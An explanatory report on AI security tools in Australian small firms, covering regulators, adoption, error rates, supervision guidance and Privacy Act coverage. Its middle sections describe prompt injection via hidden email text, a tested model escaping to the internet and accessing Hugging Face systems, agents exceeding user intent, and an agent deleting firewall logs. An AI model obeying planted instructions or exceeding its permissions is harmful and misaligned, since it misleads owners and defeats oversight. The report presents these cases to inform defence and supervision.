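# AI-assisted cyber security in Australian small firms: privacy law, cyber obligations and responsibility for failures

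## What is AI-assisted cyber security, and which Australian bodies oversee it?

AI-assisted cyber security is the use of artificial intelligence to detect attacks on computer systems, explain them to the people in charge, and recommend or carry out a response. Email filters and antivirus products have used machine learning for years. Many security products now also include language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model can answer a question about a suspicious email or draft a password policy. If it has access to the necessary software, it can also change a setting without waiting for a person.

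As of early December 2026, Australia has no single statute on AI-assisted cyber security. The rules come from privacy, critical-infrastructure, consumer and corporations law, the law of negligence, and a good deal of official guidance that has no legal force of its own. Parliament and the courts made most of this law to address other problems, and parts of it do not apply to the smallest businesses. So when an AI tool gives a small firm bad security advice, it can take some work to establish whether anyone broke a rule, who did, and who bears the loss.

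### Four ways AI enters a small firm's security

The simplest form of AI-assisted cyber security is a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot. An owner might paste in an email about an unpaid invoice and ask whether it is genuine, or ask for a cyber security policy because an insurer wants to see one. The chatbot usually has no information about the firm's systems beyond what the owner types or uploads, so advice that is sensible in general can be wrong for that firm.

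Anything the owner pastes into a chatbot also goes to the company that runs it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) is the national signals intelligence agency, and its Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) advises the public on cyber security. Its guide to AI for small business warns that some providers may train their models on what customers submit, depending on the settings or subscription type. It describes a notifiable data breach in early 2025, when a contractor to an Australian organisation uploaded personal details of people connected with a government program, including health records, to an AI system.

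AI is also built into products a firm already pays for. Email services and antivirus software score each message, file or login for risk, and newer versions add a plain-English explanation. Often nobody at the firm chose these features. They came with the subscription, perhaps in an update, and the owner may not think of them as AI.

Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* explains that, according to ASD's ACSC, an AI agent differs from a chatbot because it connects to other software, where it can plan and take actions without a person approving each step. A security agent might disable an account, block a sender or rewrite a firewall rule. On 1 May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. It warns against giving agents more access than they need, as when a scheduling bot can look at the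 meetings of all staff or an email assistant has write access to every inbox. A security agent will often need more power than either, since locking an account generally requires administrator rights.

A small firm may also rely on AI that it never sees. Many small firms pay an outside IT provider to run their computers and watch for attacks. The provider's staff may use AI to sort alerts from dozens of clients or to write the scripts that change those clients' settings. The client may never have heard of the AI supplier (the company that sells the tool), which may have built the tool on another company's model. One piece of advice can therefore depend on up to three outside businesses. ASD's guide treats this as a supply-chain risk, since a weakness in any of their systems can harm the small firm.

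### One alert, from log entry to decision

A hypothetical bookkeeping practice with nine staff keeps its email and client files with a cloud provider. At 2.14 one morning, someone logs in to the payroll officer's account from an overseas internet address, using the correct password. Attacks often begin this way. Stephanie Crowe, the head of ASD's ACSC, said in SBS News' *The common way Australians have their data stolen* that 42% of the incidents reported through ASD in 2024–25 involved stolen credentials. A thief with a working password does not need a malicious file, so antivirus software may have nothing to detect, and the login may be the only early sign of the attack.

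The cloud provider's system creates a log entry with the account name, the time, the internet address, the type of device and the result. That entry is stored on the provider's computers, so information about an employee is outside the firm before any AI has processed it. If nobody turned logging on, or the firm's plan keeps logs for only a few days, the later steps have no records to use.

Next, a detection model compares the login with the payroll officer's usual pattern and gives it a score. If the score is above a set level, the tool raises an alert. A missed detection is an attack that the tool fails to flag. A false alarm is a flag on something harmless, such as the payroll officer checking email on holiday in Bali. Raising the level reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. Suppose the nine staff each log in 20 times a day on 250 working days, which makes 45,000 logins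 a year. If the tool wrongly flags one harmless login in every 200, it produces about 225 false alarms. If one real intrusion happens that year and the tool catches it, roughly one alert in 226 is genuine. An owner who has already dismissed a hundred false alarms will probably dismiss the next alert, even if it is genuine.

A language model then turns the alert into a short summary. The product sends the model the log entry and often related data, such as recent logins, staff names and perhaps the subject lines or text of emails. The model may run on the AI supplier's servers or on those of another company, in Australia or overseas. The federal government's National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, says in *Data security* that staff can type data into an AI tool or upload it as a file, connected systems can share it, and the AI can generate or infer it. In this case, a connected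 system shares the data automatically, without anyone at the practice deciding to send it. The summary may also contain personal information that did not exist before, such as an inference that the payroll officer is overseas.

The summary can introduce two more kinds of error. A hallucination is an AI output that sounds right but is false. For example, the AI might write that the payroll officer approved the login on a phone when the log holds no record of any approval. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the AI will process, to make it misbehave. ASD's guide describes malicious instructions in a user's input, which fits a customer typing into a chatbot on a shop's website. An attacker may also be able to mislead a security tool just by emailing the payroll officer a message with white text on a white background, instructing any AI system to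 describe recent foreign logins as authorised travel. Whether that works depends on the model and on how well the supplier has separated instructions from data. A successful injection and a hallucination look the same to the owner because both produce a plausible summary that is wrong.

At 7.30 the owner reads the summary on a phone: low risk, likely travel. The owner can open the log, ring the payroll officer, lock the account or do nothing. In this case, a two-minute call would expose a hallucination or an injection, and would also clear up a false alarm. It wouldn't help with a missed detection, because there would be no alert to prompt the call. AI advice is wrong often enough that ASD tells small firms in its guide to verify outputs and keep a person involved in important decisions. If the owner instead pastes the alert into a general chatbot for a second opinion, another copy of the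 employee's details leaves the firm, possibly to a company it has no business agreement with.

An AI agent might have locked the account by 2.15, shutting the thief out five hours sooner. It could also lock out the payroll officer on pay day because of a false alarm.

### How many small firms use AI, and what cybercrime costs them

The most regular measure of adoption is the National AI Centre's monthly survey of small and medium enterprises (SMEs). Leaver (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, reported that 43% of SMEs had adopted AI to some degree in the quarter from December 2025 to February 2026, down from 45% in the previous quarter. The research firm Fifth Quadrant surveys at least 400 owners and decision-makers each month and weights the answers by industry, state and number of employees. Each quarterly figure is therefore based on about 1,200 responses, too few to tell whether the two-point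 fall reflects a real change in adoption.

A National Australia Bank (NAB) survey produced almost the same figure, with 42% of firms already using AI and another 14% planning to, according to Barnes (2026) in *AI uptake surges among SMEs*. The survey covered about 670 non-farm firms, and NAB's *Embracing AI* (2026) dates it to November and December 2025. Deloitte Access Economics found a much higher share, about two thirds of more than 1,000 businesses, though it rated only 5% as fully enabled to benefit. Dynamic Business points out that the surveys put different questions to different groups. A figure slightly over 40% is safer for that summer because two independent surveys came within a point of each other, though it covers medium firms as well as small ones.

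Cyber security is one of the main uses of AI among SMEs. Leaver found that, of the SMEs that use AI or plan to, 48% use it or intend to use it for cyber security and threat detection, just behind content generation and data analytics at 54% each. Since current users alone make up 43% of SMEs, at least one SME in five uses AI for security or intends to. The true share is probably higher, because owners who don't know their email filter contains AI won't report it. About half of current users check AI outputs before they affect customers, but that is weak evidence of whether they check security alerts.

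Part of the appeal is financial. auDA, which administers the .au domain, surveys small businesses every year, and Gliddon and Pollock (2026), in *Australian SMBs lacking in cyber security confidence, risk perception*, report that just over a third did not know what they spend on cyber security. Among the rest, the median had risen from $300 a year earlier to $500, which buys a few hours of a consultant's time at best.

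In 2025–26, the latest financial year with official figures, ASD's ACSC received more than 82,000 cybercrime reports and responded to more than 1,500 cyber security incidents, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*. The year before, it received more reports (over 84,700) but responded to fewer incidents (over 1,200), according to the Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25 factsheet for businesses and organisations* (2025).

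The average self-reported cost per report for small businesses fell slightly, from $56,600 in 2024–25 to $55,400 in 2025–26. The later figure comes from *Cyber security for small and midsize business*, by the security company CyberCX, which attributes it to ASD. For medium businesses, the average rose 45%, from $97,200 to $141,300, according to The Queenslander's *‘Take action’: alert as cyber outages set to intensify* (2026). ASD's explanation is that smaller operators cannot afford the executive-level IT staff that larger companies can. Large businesses averaged $202,700 in 2024–25.

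These averages include only victims who reported and rest on the victims' own estimates. A few very large losses can also pull an average well above what a typical firm loses. The averages don't measure losses caused by a security tool's mistake, but they do indicate the scale of what a missed alert can cost. For a firm with a $500 security budget, that is more than a hundred times the budget.

ASD's director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, expects AI to make attacks faster and more precise, and has urged organisations to put the security of their systems ahead of keeping them available. For the bookkeeping practice, that advice favours locking the account, even if this occasionally stops work for a morning.

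### What counts as a small firm

ASD's loss figures group businesses by headcount. My Business' *cybercrime costs small business $40k*, which covers an earlier threat report, defines medium businesses as those with 20 to 199 employees, the usual range in Australian statistics. Legal tests of business size differ from this and from one another. Some use turnover, and one accepts either turnover or headcount.

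| Purpose | A business is "small" if it has |
|---|---|
| Official statistics | fewer than 20 employees |
| Small business exemption from the Privacy Act | annual turnover of $3 million or less, with exceptions |
| Protection from unfair contract terms under the Australian Consumer Law | fewer than 100 employees, or turnover under $10 million |
| Exemption from the general duty to report ransom payments | annual turnover of $3 million or less |

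The ransom threshold, which the IT provider Computer One also cites, leaves most Australian businesses outside that duty.

A firm can be small for one purpose and not for another, so an owner who hears that "small businesses are exempt" needs to know which law that refers to. A wholesaler with eight staff and $15 million in turnover counts as small in the statistics but is too big for the privacy exemption. It is still protected against unfair terms in an AI supplier's standard contract because it employs fewer than 100 people. A cleaning company with 30 part-time staff and $2 million in turnover is medium-sized in the statistics, yet it may have no duties under the Privacy Act.

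### Which bodies oversee it

No single Australian regulator is responsible for AI-assisted cyber security. Each body in the table covers part of it, and a serious incident can involve several of them.

| Body | What it oversees | When a small firm meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) | Privacy Act 1988, the main law on personal information | The Act covers the firm, and the firm mishandles or loses personal information |
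| ASD's ACSC | No law; it gives advice and receives reports | The firm wants help or reports an attack |
| Department of Home Affairs | Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act) and Cyber Security Act 2024 | The firm runs or supplies critical infrastructure, or pays a ransom |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) | Australian Consumer Law, alongside state and territory agencies | The firm buys a faulty tool, faces unfair contract terms or misleads its own customers |
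| Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) | Corporations Act 2001, including directors' duties, and financial services | A director neglects those duties, or the firm holds a financial services licence |
| Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) | Banks, insurers and superannuation funds | Mostly through contracts, as a supplier to one of them |

Owners sometimes hesitate to report an attack to ASD's ACSC because they fear a penalty. ASD says it "is not a regulator" and passes on what a victim tells it only with the victim's express consent (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*). The National AI Centre has no enforcement role either. A firm that wants compensation from an AI supplier or an IT provider will generally have to negotiate for it or go to a court or tribunal, whether or not a regulator acts.

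### Acts, rules, drafts and guidance

An Act is a law that Parliament has passed, such as the Privacy Act. Many Acts let a minister or an agency make detailed rules, which are as binding as the Act itself. For instance, the $3 million threshold for reporting ransom payments is in rules made under the Cyber Security Act 2024, so a minister can change it without a new Act, although Parliament can overturn the change.

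On 31 August 2026 the government released the exposure draft of the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 for public comment. The draft is not binding. To become law, the bill must pass both houses of Parliament and receive royal assent. Duties that a minister has only announced are even further from becoming law, since there may be no draft text yet.

Guidance is official advice. Ignoring it does not in itself break the law, but a contract can require a firm to follow it. A document's name does not reliably show whether it is binding. The Australian Privacy Principles are part of the Privacy Act and bind every business the Act covers, while the Essential Eight, ASD's list of eight baseline security measures, is voluntary for most private firms.

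The House of Representatives set up a select committee on 4 June 2026 to examine the cyber security of small and medium businesses. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants to hear how SMEs handle cybercrime* reports that the committee's terms of reference include whether government guidance is adequate and easy to access, and how easily a business can buy cyber security services in Australia. The committee's survey of owners is open until January.

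## How reliable is AI security advice, and what supervision does official guidance ask for?

How closely a small firm needs to supervise an AI security tool depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether anyone at the firm would notice. The evidence on both is patchy. Official guidance asks for a fair amount of human checking, but much of that guidance is meant for organisations with their own security staff.

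### A 2023 test of AI-written security policies

*Building Resilient SMEs* (Kereopa-Yorke, 2023), a study done as part of a master's degree at Charles Sturt University, tested how well 16 language models could write cyber security policy for Australian small and medium firms. Kereopa-Yorke gave each model the same prompts and scored the answers from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity and applicability), for a maximum of 10. GPT-4 scored highest, at 8.3, followed by a Cohere model at 8.1 and Vicuna, a small open model, at 8.0. GPT-3.5 scored 7.6, eleven other models scored between 5.6 and 7.2, and DialoGPT, an older chat model, scored zero.

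Most of the models struggled with completeness, and clarity was generally low too. Of the Cohere model's 8.1 points, 6 came from full marks for relevance, accuracy and applicability, and only 2.1 from the 4 available for completeness and clarity. Omissions are hard for an owner to catch because, unlike a false statement, they give the owner nothing to look up. For example, a policy could deal sensibly with passwords and backups but never mention who may change a supplier's bank details.

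The scores are less informative than they look, and GPT-4's 8.3 out of 10 does not mean that 83% of its advice was right. Kereopa-Yorke used an automated scoring system whose baseline counted keywords from existing policy requirements. A policy telling staff that multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone) is unnecessary would still contain the right keyword. Counting keywords is better for finding omissions than errors, so the result on completeness is probably more reliable than the accuracy scores. Vicuna, a small model, also came surprisingly close to GPT-4, within 0.3 points, which suggests that the method did not separate good advice from plausible text very well. No working firm tried any of the policies.

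The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its models are more than three years old, and it tested policy writing rather than explaining alerts or changing settings. Kereopa-Yorke concluded that language models should complement human experts, so a firm with no expert on staff would need to pay one to read the policy a model writes.

### What newer tests and incidents add

Recent models are far more skilled. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight cybersecurity guidance* reports that in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete expert-level "capture the flag" tasks 73% of the time. These tasks require the model to break into a specially prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete them at expert level a year earlier. The institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete expert-level tasks.

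Breaking into a system and advising a small firm draw on much of the same knowledge, but they are different skills. These exercises also have a clear result, because the model either retrieves the text or doesn't. At the bookkeeping practice described earlier, by contrast, neither the AI nor the owner would get any sign that "low risk, likely travel" was the wrong reading of a login. The 73% is therefore good evidence that current models understand attacks, but only weak evidence of how often they misread a particular firm's alerts.

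A skilled model may also go beyond its task. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI measured the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. To get the test's solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test doesn't show how often a commercial security product would fail.

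In a more ordinary case, ABC News reported on 10 August 2026 that a gym customer's AI assistant had booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant's user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the joint guidance on agents, gives an example closer to security, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they cause restarts. A small firm could easily give an agent that instruction.

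One survey suggests that incidents with AI agents are common. Dynamic Business reports that 65% of the 418 IT and security professionals surveyed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The impacts included data exposure (61%) and disruption to operations (43%). A company that sells security for AI agents commissioned the survey. The 65% is the share of respondents with at least one incident, so a firm can't convert it into an error rate per action.

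ASD says language models "quite often make mistakes" because developers typically train them to produce answers that resemble ones people have rated highly, but do not typically train them to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge. A wrong answer can therefore be as fluent as a right one. Even an agent connected to the firm's own records may fill a gap from its general knowledge, often without marking that it has done so. In the bookkeeping practice's summary, for example, the time of the login might come from the log while "travel" is a guess. The same prompt can also lead to different actions on different occasions.

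A supplier's demonstration is therefore a poor guide. In its May 2026 guidance, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, the Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations that vendor claims and limited testing are not enough, and that they should test a tool in their own environment. A small firm can do this on a modest scale by giving the tool 50 alerts that the firm has already investigated. If the tool explains all 50 correctly, its error rate could still be as high as about 6%, using a statistical rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials to estimate the upper limit at 95% confidence. The bookkeeping practice gets about 226 alerts a year, so a 6% error rate would mean 13 or 14 wrong explanations a year. The firm can't test for missed attacks this way because it has perhaps one real intrusion a year to test on.

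### Why a person may not catch the error

Most of the guidance relies on a person to catch the AI's mistakes, but ASD lists overreliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks. It suggests asking suppliers how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. It gives no figures for how often these problems occur.

The small-business guide from the Australian Signals Directorate includes one example from outside security. In 2025 a lawyer used AI to prepare a court document and submitted it without noticing that some of the cases it cited did not exist. The lawyer was barred from owning or operating a law practice. One case can't show how often people trust AI too much, but this lawyer had legal training, a professional duty to the court and an easy way to look up each case, and a small-business owner reading a security alert has none of those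 advantages.

The survey evidence is indirect. Dynamic Business reports that around 65% of SMEs with no plans to adopt AI cited distrust of AI decisions or a strong preference for human control. The wariest owners may therefore not be the ones using these tools.

A firm also needs to limit the number of approval requests if it wants the owner to consider each one. If the bookkeeping practice's tool requested approval before every account lock, nearly all the requests would be false alarms, and the owner would soon be pressing "approve" (or "deny") out of habit.

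### What the guidance asks a small firm to do

The small-business guide that ASD's ACSC wrote with New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and the Council of Small Business Organisations Australia fits a small firm best. It came out on 14 January 2026 (NCSC-NZ, *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses*, 2026) and covers three risks: data leaks and privacy breaches, unreliable or manipulated outputs, and weaknesses in the AI supply chain.

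The guide ends with a checklist of nine items. Four are about data: what the firm can safely share, what the tool collects and where it goes, who owns it, and whether the supplier will train models on it. The other items ask whether the owner:

- understands the benefits and risks of using AI in the business
- knows where and how to fact-check the tool's outputs
- has trained staff in using AI securely
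- has confirmed that the supplier takes security seriously, for example by following a recognised standard
- knows what to do if there is a cyber incident involving the tool.

Only the item on fact-checking deals directly with bad advice, and it is the hardest one to apply to security advice. The bookkeeping practice can't use a search engine to find out whether its payroll officer logged in from overseas. Fact-checking an alert means opening the original log entry or phoning the person concerned, while checking advice about a setting means reading the product's documentation or asking the IT provider. ASD also suggests reviewing any process that uses AI, in real time for critical tasks and on a schedule for the rest.

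*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* has much more to say about security tools, but ASD wrote it for large organisations and government. Its intended readers are chief information security officers, a job that does not exist in a ten-person firm. The parts on supervision are still easy to apply. ASD asks organisations to:

- get a person's approval for any action that is high-impact or changes the state of a system
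- limit actions without approval to ones that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible"
- check AI output against evidence before acting on it
- include AI failures and hallucinations in their plans for handling incidents.

It also says that accountability for outcomes stays with people.

Almost everything a security agent does changes the state of a system and so requires approval, but some actions can be approved in advance. Locking one account for a few hours could qualify because its effect is narrow and easy to reverse. The bookkeeping practice's owner could preapprove the agent to lock any staff account after a high-risk overseas login, as long as it notifies the owner and a person can unlock the account quickly. The agent could then act at 2.15 am without waking anyone for approval. Rewriting the firewall's rules would not qualify, because a mistake could affect the whole firm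 and might be hard to trace.

The joint guidance on agents is stricter. ASD and its partner agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this advice would rule out most security agents, since even locking an account usually requires powerful access. In its July statement, ASD recommended starting with lower-risk uses and giving an agent more autonomy only as confidence grows. A small firm could reasonably follow both documents by letting a new agent only make recommendations for the first few months. The owner could then preapprove one or two actions that the agent has consistently recommended correctly.

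The agencies insist that people, never the agent itself, should decide when an agent needs approval. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In ASD's example, someone outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Without those logs, the firm may never find out what happened. Denying the agent permission to alter logs would prevent the deletion, and an IT provider can often set that up.

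The federal industry department's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which the National AI Centre released in October 2025, covers all kinds of AI. According to Dynamic Business, it has six practices, the first of which is deciding who is accountable. A firm that is just starting should name a senior leader to be responsible for AI overall, write a short AI policy and assign a specific person to each AI system. It should also keep a register of its AI systems, including AI inside other products. Where several companies are involved, it should record which is responsible for what.

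Even in a firm of ten, where the owner may be accountable for everything, the firm should name both an accountable person and a deputy, so that someone can respond if the AI agent needs approval while the owner is on a plane. The AI register may be more valuable, because it is often the first list of the AI in the email filter, the accounting package and the IT provider's tools.

The sixth practice is maintaining human control. Supervision should increase with the tool's autonomy and the stakes, and people should be able to pause the tool, override it, reverse its actions or shut it down. Under the guidance, firms should also have a way to keep critical functions running if the AI fails. A small firm could meet much of this with one page listing who can turn off each tool, how, and what the firm will use in the meantime.

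None of these documents creates a legal duty for an ordinary small firm, though a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful business would do.

### The baseline that AI doesn't replace

*Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's one-page July advice for small firms, is about attackers who use AI and doesn't recommend buying any AI. It warns that hackers may use AI to find weaknesses quickly, especially in websites, and to attack many businesses at once. It tells small firms to turn on automatic updates for computers, tablets and phones, shut down websites and features they no longer need, and reconsider using any company that stores their customers' data carelessly. It also tells firms that develop software to check it for vulnerabilities.

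The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) also wants each firm to identify the person or company responsible for the security of its websites and ask them four questions. Three are about whether the software is reputable, supported, securely configured and promptly updated. The last is how quickly they would notice a hack and tell the owner, and whether they could fix the problem, remove the hacker and restore the site from a recent backup. An owner needs no technical knowledge to ask that question, and can learn something even from a vague answer. In its guidance for medium-sized businesses, ASD also asks them to rehearse their incident plans and review security logs promptly.

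For larger organisations, ASD recommends a strong baseline in line with the Essential Eight before relying on AI. The eight measures are:

- updating applications promptly
- updating operating systems promptly
- using multi-factor authentication
- restricting administrator privileges
- allowing only approved applications to run
- restricting Microsoft Office macros, the small programs inside documents
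- turning off risky features in browsers and other applications
- making regular backups.

Several of these also limit the damage when AI advice is wrong. Multi-factor authentication might have kept out the thief who had the payroll officer's password, and the quality of the AI's summary would then have mattered much less. A tested backup helps a firm recover from an AI agent's mistake as well as from an attack.

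Some of the Essential Eight controls are difficult for a small firm. Cornelius Mare of the security company Fortinet told Information Age that many of them suit large businesses with IT capabilities that small ones can't match. Fortinet sells security products, but audits of federal agencies support his point. Auditors found that the Department of Parliamentary Services fell short on seven of eight key controls, even though it had been required to adopt the Essential Eight for years. A ten-person firm with automatic updates, multi-factor authentication and tested backups has made a reasonable start.

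The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) launched a successor to the Essential Eight on 15 October 2026, according to its *ASD Essentials*. The successor's first three chapters cover enterprise IT, operational technology (the systems that run industrial equipment) and the cloud. ASD aims it mainly at government, critical infrastructure and large organisations, but the cloud chapter is for organisations that run entirely on online services, as many small firms do. ASD plans to retire the Essential Eight within two years and will maintain both frameworks during the transition, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. It says work already done under the Essential Eight will still be relevant. A firm whose customer contract or insurance policy refers to the Essential Eight should keep following it until the other party agrees to a change.

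### Questions to ask a supplier

ASD's May guidance includes 38 questions for suppliers, in two appendices. Some ask for things like a machine-readable list of every component in the AI, which would be of little use to a small firm because nobody there could assess the answer. A ten-person firm could realistically ask these seven, which put some of ASD's questions into plainer words:

- What information does the tool collect, where does it go, and do you keep it or train models on it? The National AI Centre suggests similar questions for any AI provider.
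- What can the tool do without asking us, and can we turn each of those actions off? Ask to see the settings page.
- How often does it raise false alarms or miss attacks at businesses like ours? Figures from real customers are worth much more than laboratory results.
- How does it show that it is unsure? A tool that sounds equally confident about everything gives the owner no clue about which alerts to check.
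- Can we see the records behind a recommendation, and a log of everything the tool has done?
- If the AI stops working, what happens to the rest of our protection?
- Who is accountable when the AI makes an error, and how do you find, investigate and fix errors?

A firm paying a few hundred dollars a year is unlikely to get a personal reply from a global software company. It will find some of the answers in the product's documentation and terms of service. The firm's IT provider is a better source than the software company, since it usually chose the tool and may have dozens of clients using it. If the firm can't find out from either the provider or the documentation what the tool does without approval, it should limit the tool to making recommendations.

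Suppliers often answer only part of the last question. They may describe how customers report an error and how engineers fix it, without saying who pays for the damage. An owner should ask about that separately and get the answer in writing. The owner should also ask the IT provider whether its staff review the AI's recommendations before acting on them, and treat "the system handles that" as a no.

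### An agent proposes to disable a mail rule

Suppose the bookkeeping practice's agent flags the 2.14 am login and, a few minutes later, proposes to disable a mail rule. A mail rule is an automatic instruction to move, forward, hold or delete certain emails. Thieves who get into a mailbox often create one to copy useful messages to themselves or hide replies from the owner. But firms also use mail rules for protection, such as holding suspicious emails until someone has looked at them. The agent might describe disabling either kind of rule as "disable mail rule to resolve email issue".

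Before approving anything, the owner should open the rule and see what it does, because the agent's summary could be a hallucination or the result of a prompt injection. An attacker who wanted to get a fake invoice past the firm's filter might well send an email telling any AI that reads it to turn the filter off. The owner should also check who created the rule and when. If it appeared in the payroll officer's mailbox at 2.20 am, six minutes after the overseas login, the owner should phone the payroll officer rather than send an email, since the thief may be reading that mailbox.

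| Check | Rule that forwards the payroll officer's emails to an outside address | Firm-wide rule that holds suspicious emails |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the firm disables it? | The copying stops | Suspicious emails reach staff |
| Can the firm reverse that? | Yes, if it keeps a copy of the rule | It can restore the rule, but can't undo a click on a bad link |
| May the agent act alone? | Only if the owner has preapproved this exact action | No |
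| Who signs off? | The owner or the named deputy, in advance or at the time | The owner or the named deputy, after talking to the IT provider |

Waiting until 7.30 am to disable the forwarding rule also carries a risk, because emails sent out before then can't be recovered. Wrongly disabling a harmless rule might mean that a few messages don't get forwarded, so this action is a good candidate for preapproval. The owner could write: "The agent may disable, but not delete, any new rule that forwards one person's email outside the firm. It must save a copy and notify me." The agent would need permission to change rules but not to read or send everyone's email, and the email system may not allow such a narrow permission. If the only option is access to every inbox, the agent should recommend the change and leave a person to make it.

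The owner remains responsible for actions they preapprove, because they made the decision when they wrote the instruction. They should read the agent's log in the morning to check that it followed that instruction. If the agent disabled a rule that the payroll officer had set for a good reason, the owner can turn the rule back on and narrow the instruction.

If the thief created the rule, disabling it stops the forwarding but leaves the thief with a working password. Someone still has to reset the password, sign the account out on every device and look for other changes. The firm also needs to keep the disabled rule and the login records, which may be the only evidence of which emails the thief took.

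## Does the Privacy Act apply to a small firm?

The emails that the thief copied from the bookkeeping practice probably contain other people's names, salaries and bank details. The practice can have a problem under the Privacy Act only if the Act covers it, and the Act doesn't cover most businesses with annual turnover of $3 million or less. The Australian Law Reform Commission, which recommended abolishing this small business exemption, cited an estimate that up to 94% of Australian businesses may be exempt. That estimate is nearly two decades old, and the exemption has some large exceptions.

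### How the $3 million test works

Under section 6D of the Act, available in AustLII's *Privacy Act 1988*, a business is small if its turnover in the previous financial year was $3 million or less. Throughout 2026–27, the relevant figure is therefore turnover in 2025–26. A business that didn't operate in the previous year uses its turnover for the current year instead. According to the OAIC's *Small business*, a firm without a full year of trading should project its income over twelve months. A shop that takes $900,000 in its first three months is on course for $3.6 million and should assume that the Act covers it.

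Turnover means income from all sources, not profit. A wholesaler with $3.2 million in sales and $90,000 in profit is over the limit. The OAIC leaves out assets, capital gains and the proceeds of capital sales, so a consultancy that earns $800,000 and sells its office for $2.5 million is still under the limit.

Under section 6D(4)(a), an owner permanently loses the exemption if the business's turnover exceeds $3 million in any financial year that ends after they take it on. The OAIC's checklist goes back to 2002. A firm that reached $3.1 million in 2021–22 and has made $2 million a year since then is still under the Act. Someone who buys that firm can ignore the years that ended before the purchase, except the most recent one, which still counts for the ordinary previous-year test.

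The Act doesn't add the turnover of separate businesses together. A person or company running two businesses that each turn over $2 million can be exempt for both, though it may be arguable whether two shops are separate businesses. If one of them turns over $3.5 million, the owner loses the exemption for both. A company also loses the exemption if it is related to another company whose business is too big to be exempt. The OAIC applies the Corporations Act test, under which a parent company and its subsidiary are related. A subsidiary of a national retailer therefore has to comply with the Act from its first day, even if it turns over only $500,000.

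### What brings a smaller firm in

Some activities bring a firm under the Act whatever its turnover. Depending on the activity, the Act covers either the whole firm or only part of its work.

| What the firm does | What the Act then covers |
|---|---|
| Provides a health service and holds health information outside its employee records | The whole firm |
| Trades in personal information without consent or legal authority | The whole firm |
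| Works under a Commonwealth contract, including as a subcontractor | Its work under that contract |
| Runs a credit reporting business | The whole firm, with special rules for credit information |
| Has duties under anti-money-laundering law | Its handling of information in connection with those duties |
| Holds tax file numbers | Its handling of those numbers |
| Opts in | The whole firm |

The OAIC counts complementary therapists, child care centres and private schools as health services, along with doctors and dentists. Trading in personal information means disclosing someone's information for "a benefit, service or advantage", or giving such a benefit to collect it, so two shops that swap customer lists are trading even if no money changes hands. They keep the exemption if the customers consented.

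A Commonwealth contract is a contract to provide services to, or on behalf of, a federal agency. According to the OAIC, a firm that only receives federal funding for its own activities isn't a contractor in this sense. The Act can also cover a small firm for rarer reasons, such as operating a database of residential tenants or being accredited under the Consumer Data Right, the scheme that lets customers share their banking and energy data.

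The rule on tax file numbers affects far more firms than any of these, because almost every employer holds its employees' numbers. It doesn't require them to follow the rest of the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). The bookkeeping practice would have to protect every tax file number in its clients' payroll files even if it were otherwise exempt.

The OAIC recommends that small firms consider opting in to the Privacy Act, mainly because customers may trust them more. A firm that opts in must meet the same standards as a large company, so an owner should find out what those are before signing up.

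### The change of 1 July 2026

On 1 July 2026, anti-money-laundering duties began to apply to real estate agents, conveyancers, lawyers, accountants, dealers in precious metals and stones, and firms that provide trust and company services. A business with these duties is called a "reporting entity". The duties depend on the services a business provides, so an accountant who provides none of the listed services does not have them. AUSTRAC, which administers the anti-money-laundering law, publishes guidance on which services count. The bookkeeping practice would need to check whether its services are listed before assuming it is exempt.

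Estimates of how many firms this affects are rough. The law firm HWL Ebsworth, in *Small businesses, big change*, says "thousands" of businesses must comply with the Privacy Act for the first time, while Ayetech, an IT company, says over 100,000 small businesses are affected.

Advisers also disagree about how much of the Privacy Act applies to these firms. Ayetech tells them that they face the Act's "full force", even with turnover of $200,000. Meridian Lawyers similarly says that they need to comply with the Act, and mentions no limit. HWL Ebsworth and *AML / CTF Reforms* (Wolbers and Hamman, 2026) say that the APPs apply only to personal information that a small firm handles for anti-money-laundering purposes.

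The narrower view is right. Section 6E(1A), in AustLII's copy of the Act, applies the Act to a small reporting entity's activities "for the purposes of, or in connection with" anti-money-laundering matters. Two subsections later, the Act applies to all the activities of small employee associations, such as unions. Parliament evidently chose not to cover reporting entities as broadly.

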